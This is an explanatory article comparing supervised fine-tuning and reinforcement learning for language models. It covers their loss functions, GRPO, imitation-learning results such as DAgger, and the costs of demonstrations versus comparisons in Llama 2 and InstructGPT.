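# The limits of supervised fine-tuning: data, generalisation and the comparison with reinforcement learning

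## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to a model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. This produces the base model, which can continue almost any document but has not yet been trained to answer people. Developers use two methods for most of this further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

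Most current assistants have been trained with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). This leaves open what each method contributes, and in particular how well its effects generalise to situations absent from training. If the two methods differ in this respect, the cause might be the method itself or the amount and kind of data usually used with it. The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", in use since 2025, is one proposed answer.

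### From base model to assistant

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France. The model may respond with the same question about Germany, and then about Italy, because it continues the prompt as a list of questions. It may well contain the name of the city, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions.

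To supply that practice, developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers to imitate. A person or another model can write them. Developers put every demonstration into one fixed format, in which special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's, and train the model on them. When somebody uses the model, the software ends the input with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the trained model's most probable continuation is an answer.

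RL usually comes after SFT. In the recipe it set out in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI began with SFT on roughly ten thousand demonstrations. People then compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements and used its scores for RL. For problems with checkable answers, developers now often replace the reward model with a verifier, which in the simplest case is a short program that compares the model's final answer with the right one. Recipes have also grown longer. In several from 2026 that Lambert describes, developers start with general SFT, train separate specialist models with more SFT and a great deal of RL, and then merge the specialists' skills into one model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or probabilities of another.

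### The SFT loss

Write x for the prompt, y for the example answer, yₜ for its token at position t, and π for the model. RL researchers call π a policy: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The loss on one demonstration is

L(x, y) = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average of this number over all demonstrations as small as possible. Suppose the example answer is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model has reached the last word. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, and the update pushes hard to raise it. Pretraining uses the same loss. The main differences are the data and the fact that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions.

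In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the example's own earlier tokens, never from tokens it generated itself. Because probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of the example's next token lowers the probability of the alternatives at that position. The loss does not distinguish between alternatives that are mistakes and those that are other good ways to say the same thing.

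### The RL objective

In RL the answer y comes from the model. Each complete answer that it produces in training is a rollout, and a reward r(x, y) scores it. Training tries to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the model's own answers to them. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. The number β sets how much drift costs. Many recent runs on checkable problems set it to zero.

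KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over answers y drawn from P, so swapping P and Q can change the result. Suppose the reference model produces two phrasings equally often, while the trained model produces one of them 99 times in 100. The divergence is 0.64 when averaged over the trained model's answers. It is 1.61 when averaged over the reference model's answers, because half of those use the phrasing that the trained model now rarely produces. The RL penalty averages over the trained model's answers, so it falls most heavily on answers that the reference model would hardly ever have produced, and rather lightly on old answers that the trained model has stopped producing.

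The policy that maximises this objective is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model solves a problem three times in eight, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy solves it 62% of the time at β = 1 and practically always at β = 0.1. An answer that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. An answer that it would write once in a billion attempts is also out of reach in practice, since no training run will ever sample it.

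Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both amount to minimising a KL divergence, but in opposite directions. Up to a constant, the SFT loss is KL(demonstrations ‖ model), which averages over the demonstrations. RL minimises KL(model ‖ best policy), which averages over the model's own answers. Some explanations of why the two methods behave differently start from this asymmetry.

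### One prompt, eight answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm. The older standard algorithm trains an additional network, about as large as the model, to predict the reward an answer will get, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards with one another, so it doesn't need the additional network.

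Say the prompt is a mathematics problem and the model writes eight rollouts, of which the verifier finds three correct. The rewards are three ones and five zeros. Their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get what RL researchers call the advantage:

- correct rollout: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
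- wrong rollout: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

Every token of a correct rollout receives +1.29, and the update makes it more probable in its context. Every token of a wrong rollout receives −0.77 and becomes less probable. Across the three correct and five wrong rollouts, these values sum to zero, apart from rounding. GRPO also limits the size of the step. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction, that token stops contributing to further updates on the same batch.

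Each rollout's advantage depends on how the whole group did. Had only one rollout been correct, it would have received +2.65 and the seven wrong ones −0.38 each. Had seven been correct, the single failure would have received −2.65. When all eight agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, whether it can already solve the problem reliably or is nowhere near solving it. The division by the standard deviation is disputed. Lambert reports a proposal to drop it because it gives too much weight to prompts on which nearly all the rollouts agree. Without it, however, a hard problem that only one rollout solves counts for less, and that may be the problem worth learning from.

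### Four differences, and how they get mixed up

SFT and RL change a model's parameters in similar ways. Each update raises or lowers the log-probability of some tokens by some weight. *DeepSeekMath* therefore uses a single formula for SFT and several kinds of RL. In this formula, the methods differ only in where the text comes from, what supplies the reward, and how the algorithm turns that reward into a weight. In SFT, the text is the demonstration and every token has the same positive weight.

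The difference between supervised fine-tuning and RL that researchers discuss most is where the training text comes from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues organise their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), around it. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, at its current stage. Off-policy data come from people, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. (The terms "online" and "offline" refer instead to whether new data keep arriving during training.) Off-policy answers can show a model things it would hardly ever produce unaided, while on-policy answers direct the feedback at the mistakes it actually makes. The reward may indicate only success or failure, but, as *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues in favour of RL, it applies to text that the model actually writes. In practice, RL is rarely strictly on-policy, because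 developers often take several update steps on one batch or generate rollouts on separate machines with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

Training a model on its own answers is separate from training it with a reward, though most comparisons change both at once. Rejection sampling can separate the two. A developer samples many answers from the model, keeps only those that pass a check, and runs ordinary SFT on them. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) repeats this over successive rounds. In each round, the current model writes eight answers to each question and is then trained with the plain SFT loss on those that are correct and short enough. The data are therefore on-policy even though the loss doesn't use an advantage. If such a procedure did as well as GRPO, the improvement would be due to the source of the answers rather than the RL algorithm.

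Rejection sampling also discards the wrong rollouts, whereas GRPO trains on them. In the example, five of the eight rollouts were wrong, and all five changed the model. SFT on correct answers lowers the probability of everything that differs from the demonstration, but its training data doesn't show which of those alternatives are errors, or which errors this model tends to make.

SFT also gives finer-grained feedback than GRPO in its basic form. It supplies a target at every token, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that this often lets it learn from few samples. Basic GRPO applies one number to a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens. If a rollout has nine correct steps and an error in the tenth, every token receives −0.77, including those in the correct steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a remedy in which another model scores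 each reasoning step. However, denser feedback is not always better, because much of what SFT enforces at each token is one writer's choice of words, and a correct answer worded differently also incurs a loss.

The last difference is easy to overlook because it lies in how people set up experiments, not in the algorithms. Hou and colleagues point out that their RL runs generate eight rollouts per prompt, while the usual SFT dataset has one correct answer per prompt. Two runs can therefore use the same problems and still differ eightfold in the number of answers seen. SFT could use more answers per problem, as in OpenMathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems with an average of 23 worked answers each. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) nonetheless treats one answer per problem as the more realistic setting for SFT, since getting several good answers in most fields would mean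 paying experts or running a leading model. For a fair comparison, researchers have to choose whether to give both methods equal prompts, equal answers or equal cost, and the result may depend on that choice.

### Three meanings of "generalises"

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for at least three abilities. The weakest is solving new cases of the same task. For example, a model trained on some algebra problems solves others of the same kind. These test cases are in-distribution, meaning they resemble the training cases.

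A harder test is whether the model still succeeds when the problems differ from those it trained on. Such test cases are called out-of-distribution (OOD), but the label means little unless the change is specified. *DeepSeekMath* trains with RL on English problems from two mathematics collections and counts its other tests as out-of-domain, including mathematics problems in Chinese. Hou and colleagues train on mathematics and test on science, planning and language understanding, which is a much larger change. In an unrelated subject, the model's old habits may merely be of no use, but when a rule changes, they produce wrong answers. If a game's cards take on new values, for example, the model has to follow the new instruction against its training.

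The third sense of generalisation is whether the model keeps the abilities it had before training. Fine-tuning on one task can damage performance on others, and researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Zhao and colleagues count a behaviour as lost if the model had a non-negligible probability of producing it before training but not after. A model that learns to solve new mathematics problems, and even carries the skill over to physics, generalises well in the other two senses but may still become worse at French. An experiment that measures one of these three abilities is weak evidence about the other two.

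### What each method runs out of

SFT needs prompts with good answers. It trains the model to imitate whatever answers it is given, so it depends heavily on the quality of these demonstrations, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. Somebody has to write each one, or a capable model has to generate it and somebody has to check it. Further passes over the same dataset repeat the same answers.

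RL needs prompts whose answers can be checked reliably. It can then keep sampling new answers to the same prompt for as long as the developer will pay for computing time. Checking is easy for a sum with a known result or a computer program that must pass a set of tests. An explanation of an economic concept has no such check, so developers use a reward model trained on preference data (records of which of two answers a judge preferred). The reward model's scores only approximate quality, and Lambert warns that if training optimises them hard enough, they keep rising while the answers get worse.

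Demonstrations and checks can partly substitute for each other. With a way to check answers and enough samples, rejection sampling turns problems without solutions into demonstrations, and a demonstration that ends in a definite result can serve as the answer key for RL. Neither conversion helps with a problem that the sampling model never solves, because every rollout scores zero and rejection sampling keeps nothing. A correct answer then has to come from a person or a stronger model.

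## Learning to drive from demonstrations: how small errors add up

During SFT, a language model learns to continue from the earlier tokens of an example. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, which may include mistakes that no example contains. Researchers in imitation learning, the study of how machines can learn a task by copying an expert, described this mismatch long before chat assistants existed. Much of their early evidence comes from video games.

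In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so bad steering can send the kart over the edge. The game then puts it back in the middle of the track. The researchers recorded a human expert's joystick position for every game image and trained a linear model to predict the position from the pixels. This is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with the expert's situations as inputs and the expert's actions as targets. SFT is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

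The cloned driver kept falling off the track, and further laps of demonstration did not help. The expert's laps were nearly all alike, and they rarely showed how to recover from a bad position because the expert was rarely in one. A small steering error took the learner somewhere the demonstrations did not cover, where its next prediction was less reliable and could take it further off course. Researchers call this difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use covariate shift. Here it arises because the learner's own actions determine what it meets next.

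### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had worked out how much small errors can add up. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a penalty of at most 1. In the situations that the expert meets, the learner picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal version of the argument. It assumes the worst case, in which a learner that makes a mistake receives the full penalty at every step from then on.

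- The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, since t − 1 correct steps have to precede it.
- It costs at most H − t + 1, the number of steps left, counting the current one.
- The expected loss is therefore at most the sum of ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹(H − t + 1) over all t from 1 to H.
- The factor (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ is never more than 1, so the sum is at most ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1), which is εH(H + 1)/2 and so no more than εH².

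The loss cannot exceed H either, which gives

expected loss ≤ min(H, εH²)

For a task of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 0.001 × 200² = 40. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. With compounding, the exact expected loss is about 19, because the learner makes a mistake in 18% of runs and loses an average of 104 steps in each of them. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises the bound to 160, whereas without compounding the loss would only double, to 0.4.

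A real learner comes closer to the bound when mistakes are harder to recover from. Recovery is fairly easy in Super Tux Kart, because a kart that falls off is put back in the middle of the track. Ross and Bagnell constructed a task in which a learner with error rate ε loses about εH², so the bound cannot be improved in general. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would copy the expert in that task perfectly after a single demonstration. The example therefore shows how much a learner can lose at a given error rate, but not how high an error rate cloning produces.

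### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the researchers record every situation it reaches, including those it reached by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken there.
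4. The researchers add the new pairs to all the earlier data and retrain the learner on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version that performs best in validation.

In the racing game, each round added one lap of data, or about a thousand images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. With SMILe, an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell that also trains in rounds, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

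For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed Mario right against one. The cloned player often ended up in that position and stayed there. Again, more demonstrations made no difference. DAgger's player also got stuck in the early rounds, but DAgger added those moments to the training data, labelled with the expert's action, and later versions got free. They covered about 3,000 units per stage, out of an average stage length of about 4,250.

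A third test, closer to language, was to recognise handwritten words one letter at a time, with the learner's own prediction of the previous letter as part of the input. The learner got 82% of letters right without using the previous letter, 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, probably because most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes do not affect.

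DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert acts from then on. Apart from a constant, DAgger's loss is at most uεH, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. If the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of five steps, u is 5 and the bound in the example above is 5 × 0.001 × 200 = 1, compared with 40. If the expert cannot recover from some mistakes, u can be as large as H, and the advantage disappears.

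DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training. A developer can collect ordinary demonstrations once and reuse them for any learner, but in DAgger the expert has to label the new situations that the current learner reaches in each round. If the expert is a planning program, this takes computing time. A human expert has to judge the right joystick position at each moment of a lap that the learner is driving badly.

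### Is the growth unavoidable?

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether the H² comes from behaviour cloning or from the problem itself. They consider tasks with |S| situations, N demonstrations and a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation. Cloning then loses at most about |S|H²/N, and they prove that no method can do better on every such task, even if it may query the expert while it practises. In the situations that the N demonstrations miss, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where its own actions lead, and one can design a task in which a wrong guess hurts performance for the rest of the run. DAgger does better only in tasks where the learner can recover from its mistakes. If the learner knows in advance how each action changes the situation, a different algorithm can reduce the growth from H² to H^1.5.

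A more favourable result for SFT comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, who analyse cloning with the log loss, the same loss that SFT uses. For a deterministic expert they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies from which the learner chooses. The number of steps does not appear. Suppose an answer is simply right or wrong, so that R = 1, and take a million candidate policies, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 demonstrations. The bound is 0.015, so the learner succeeds at most 1.5 percentage points less often than the expert, whether answers are 200 tokens long or 20,000. Twice as many demonstrations halve the bound.

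The older analysis bounds the error rate at a typical step and multiplies by H to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. Learner and expert are in the same situation until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is driving. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to control it. This is compatible with the Ross and Bagnell bound, because a learner with a fixed ε can still lose εH², but under the right conditions more demonstrations reduce ε enough to offset the extra length.

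Those conditions matter for language models. One is that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, which is true of a transformer, the usual design for a language model. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a separate rule for each step, so their learner has H times as much to learn, which explains why the two results appear to conflict. Total reward must also stay bounded as the task gets longer; if every step earns its own reward, the loss grows in proportion to H. The 1/n rate holds only for deterministic experts. For an expert who varies, the error generally shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The slower rate applies to most SFT data, because people word the same answer differently each time.

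The most doubtful condition is that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by always giving the imitator the same architecture as the expert. With a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen as they lengthened runs from 50 steps to 500. The gap did widen in their one language task, in which a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert having to be more complex for longer strings. The size of the expert's weights is consistent with that explanation, though it is an indirect measure of complexity.

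A model that learns from people, or from a much larger model, probably cannot match its expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with the log loss can then multiply the error of the best available policy by a factor that grows with H. It also proves that no other loss that adds up token by token can avoid this, even if the model can query the expert during training. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without covariate shift, in which one parameter has to serve both a common and a rare kind of prompt. The rare kind adds to the loss at every token of a long answer, so training fits it at the expense of the common kind. Long answers can therefore go wrong for a reason that DAgger would not fix.

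### Text, backtracking and agents

The usual reason for letting a learner practise is that it can learn to recover from its mistakes, as when a kart steers back to the middle of the track. A language model cannot delete a token, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this reason does not obviously apply to language models unless they have some way to backtrack. A model can still write a correction, but whether that amounts to recovery depends on what the developer scores. If only the final answer counts, a slip that the model corrects in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) adds only a few tokens, and u is small. If the developer scores a finished letter, a wrong date in it still counts as an error.

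Models seem to err more often when their context contains their own earlier errors, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Hiding all but the most recent turns reduced the effect, but prompting the models to check their work did not eliminate it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which builds on these experiments, found that the effect did not depend on model size and disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. This fits the idea that being able to backtrack matters. It is weaker evidence about SFT because the experiments did not compare training methods.

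Agents, models that run commands and edit files over many turns, resemble the kart more closely because their actions change the environment as well as the text. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied "student" models that had learned to repair software bugs by imitating a stronger "expert" model. They compared the histories of student and expert turn by turn on ten problems. The gap widened sharply between turns 10 and 30 and then kept growing. To address this, they let the student start a repair, switched to the expert at a random turn, and trained the student only on the expert's part of the successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a student with 32 billion parameters solved 39% after training on 961 of these mixed runs and 961 ordinary demonstrations, compared with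 36% after training on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a version closer to the original, in which student and teacher take turns at random and the teacher labels every turn. It also did better than on-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger in which the student writes everything and the teacher gives feedback on each token. Their results on the same benchmark make it possible to compare the gain from DAgger with the gain from plain SFT:

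| Student | Before training | SFT | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 11.2% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% |

Plain SFT accounts for about 70% of the total improvement in both rows. Covariate shift probably explains at least part of the rest. In situations the smaller student had reached itself, its divergence from its teacher fell from 0.27 to 0.10 during SFT, then rose to 0.126. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

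In both studies the expert was another model, which is easy to consult but has to be better than the student. Lauffer and colleagues also tried training students without an expert, using the students' own successful runs. The student with 7 billion parameters improved little, if at all, and the one with 32 billion became much worse.

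## Llama 2: the cost of written answers and of comparisons

Human experts are slower to consult than models, and developers have to pay them and check their work. Meta faced these problems in 2023, when it trained Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat assistants with up to 70 billion parameters. It bought 27,540 demonstrations, then switched to collecting comparisons between pairs of the model's answers. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the decision and explains why a team that had mostly favoured demonstrations changed its mind.

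### From 27,540 demonstrations to 1.4 million comparisons

Meta's team began with public data, which included millions of demonstrations from third parties, but found many of the examples too similar or too poor in quality, particularly for dialogue. The team set them aside, trained on a much smaller number commissioned from annotation vendors, and saw a notable improvement. It judged that tens of thousands of examples were enough. Touvron and colleagues give no scores for this step. The new examples also differed from the old in source, style and quality, so it is unclear which difference mattered. LIMA, another project from that year, also got good results from a small, clean set.

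A check of 180 examples helped to persuade the researchers to shift their effort from written answers to comparisons. They compared the annotators' answers with answers sampled from the fine-tuned model and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. If a model already writes about as well as its annotators, it has little to learn from more of their answers. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers gave no figure for "often", and with 180 examples even an exact share near one half would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

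To make a comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. They averaged 3.9 turns of conversation and about 800 tokens. Meta used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It had to keep collecting comparisons in weekly batches, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the assistant's answers no longer resemble those in the reward model's training data.

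Many of these comparisons contained little information. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 81% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but 55% of the time when they had found the two nearly equal, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, the reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended. Meta had discarded public demonstrations, but it kept public comparisons in the reward models' training data and saw no harm from them. A likely reason for the difference is that SFT trains a model to copy everything about an answer, including its clumsy phrases, while a reward model only has to learn which of two answers is better.

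Meta's RL was also closer to SFT than the name suggests. Until the fourth of five versions, the team used only rejection sampling, in which the reward model picked the best of the largest model's answers to each prompt, and models of all sizes were trained on those picks. Meta had in effect used the comparisons to produce new demonstrations, written by one model and chosen by another. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhymes, and the team recovered the ability by adding the best samples from all earlier versions.

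### The precedent of InstructGPT

OpenAI had already collected far more judgements than written answers for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists 12,725 prompts with demonstrations and 33,207 prompts for the reward model. For each reward-model prompt, an annotator ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons, and the whole set contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million.

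These pairs convey much of the same information. When OpenAI shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the researchers had to process all the pairs from a prompt together. The number of demonstrations also overstates how much annotators wrote. They sometimes wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI built several demonstrations from it by showing different examples. The answers were short by today's standards, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts that the contractors wrote themselves. The RL stage used another 31,144 prompts, for which nobody had to write or rank answers.

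### The team's change of mind

Many on Meta's team at first preferred demonstrations because they provide a denser signal, while RL was known to be unstable. By the end, Touvron and colleagues considered RL highly effective, especially relative to the money and time it required.

Part of Touvron and colleagues' explanation is that even proficient annotators write very differently from one another, and some of their answers are poor. If one demonstration in ten is careless, the SFT loss is lowest when the model also writes carelessly one time in ten, because the loss does not treat careless examples as worse than the rest. A reward model can give careless answers a low score, and RL then makes them rarer. Touvron and colleagues show that low-scoring answers gradually disappeared from successive versions of the assistant, but training that optimises the score should have this effect, so it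 is weaker evidence than human ratings. The bounds for behaviour cloning offer some independent support, since cloning generally learns more slowly from an expert who varies.

The Llama 2 paper also argues that the writing ability of the most skilled annotators limits what SFT can achieve. In a comparison, the model writes the answers and the annotator only has to recognise the better one. People can often do this for work they could not have produced, just as someone who cannot paint can still criticise a painting. This does not show that judging is also easier than writing for a model to learn.

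Touvron and colleagues argue for the ceiling but do not measure it. They report no run in which they spent the money for comparisons on more demonstrations or better writers, and in the check of 180 examples, the model's answers were roughly as good as its annotators'. Comparisons are also noisy. OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, even though OpenAI had screened them partly for agreement with its researchers.

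### What goes into a good demonstration

Meta put prospective annotators through four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the next two, candidates had to agree with the team on sensitive topics and on what makes a good answer. In the last, they answered at least six prompts, and the team graded the answers by hand. Content managers then reviewed the annotations and approved, corrected or rejected them. The team found that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different models, so developers need to check vendors' data themselves.

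Checking annotators' work takes skilled time because most prompts have no answer key. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat this as a contract problem. The company pays for effort it cannot see, and it cannot infer that effort from the finished model, which has trained on many people's work mixed together. They propose a bonus for annotators who do well on hidden test questions, which must look ordinary but have nearly certain answers. They tried this with comparisons, where some pairs contain one plainly better answer. It is harder to see how a hidden question could test a written essay without somebody reading it.

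Annotators can differ widely even when the task is simple. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which 4,048 crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The workers' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%, yet ordinary SFT gives all of them equal weight. On three datasets of this kind, a method that learns how reliable each annotator is beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. However, the method needs a fixed set of possible labels, which written answers don't have.

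Even a flawless demonstration can be of little use if its prompt is unlike anything users ask. OpenAI fine-tuned two GPT-3 models, each on about a million examples from a different public collection. On its customers' prompts, both did slightly worse than the one trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Companies that already have users can therefore collect good prompts more easily.

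### Dividing a fixed budget

Meta's history cannot show what would have happened with a different mixture of data. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) varied the mixture in over 1,000 training runs. They used models with up to 8 billion parameters and budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, and trained separately for summarising, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. Each run used all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of its examples for SFT, and the rest were comparisons.

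They trained on the comparisons mostly with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and π₀ is again the frozen reference model. At the start, the model equals the reference, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. The model never writes an answer during this training. All the pairs exist beforehand, so DPO in this form is offline and mostly off-policy. The experiments therefore compare two kinds of annotation, and say much less about RL on a model's own rollouts.

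With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, the best results generally came from giving more of the money to comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter spent on SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters spent on SFT. In absolute numbers:

| | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| Larger budget | 15,000 | 5,000 |

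The larger budget contains more of both, but its 13,750 additional demonstrations brought no clear benefit, except in following precise instructions. This fits Meta's impression that demonstrations stop helping fairly early. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone. However, the mathematics demonstrations used problems from GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems, so a set of 15,000 had to repeat problems with different solutions. More varied problems might have kept SFT improving for longer.

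Dropping SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. In 50 answers they checked by hand, the base model often gave a result without any reasoning. DPO on 10,000 comparisons made it write more steps, but often rambling ones. In one problem, the model had to find the price of a pair of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels together, one priced at $33 and the other at twice that. The base model answered $200. After DPO alone, the model repeatedly wrote the same meaningless line of arithmetic. After 1,000 demonstrations, it laid out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and got $94. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it reached the right answer, $104. Across the whole test, giving less than 10% of the budget to SFT before DPO raised scores by 15 to 20%.

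Their explanation is that step-by-step solutions are very different from what the base model writes, and DPO penalises moving far from the reference model. Training on a few demonstrations first moves the reference closer to those solutions. Consistent with this, weakening the penalty helped slightly. The source of the mathematics pairs probably contributed too. Raghavendra and colleagues sampled them from a model that had already had SFT on 1,000 solutions, so the pairs resembled the answers of a model after SFT much more than those of the base model. Online RL would not have this mismatch, because it scores whatever the current model writes.

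### When the two kinds of data have different prices

The analysis so far counted each demonstration and each comparison as one example. Raghavendra and colleagues repeated it with different prices for the two. For their own mathematics data, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote demonstrations for $0.0023 each and judged comparisons for $0.0011 each, a ratio of about 2:1. For human work, they cite $0.50 to $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They describe this ratio as between 2:1 and 1:1, but at the prices they cite it is between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1.

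At $1 and $0.67, the smaller budget in the table above would come to about $3,800 and the larger one to about $18,400. The researchers also simulated cases where a demonstration cost ten times, five times or a fifth as much as a comparison. Spending most of the money on SFT was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. The calculations assume that prompts are free, which favours neither kind of data but leaves out a cost both share.

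At the same human prices, Meta's comparisons would have cost about $950,000 and its demonstrations at most $28,000. Both figures are probably far too low, given how long Meta's conversations were. *RL Environments*, a web page about the costs of RL, gives a second-hand estimate from Lambert of $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2 with human feedback. Meta almost certainly spent much more in total on comparisons than on demonstrations. That choice makes sense if another comparison was worth more to Meta than another demonstration, even if comparisons were not a cheap way to train a model.

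### Prices in 2026

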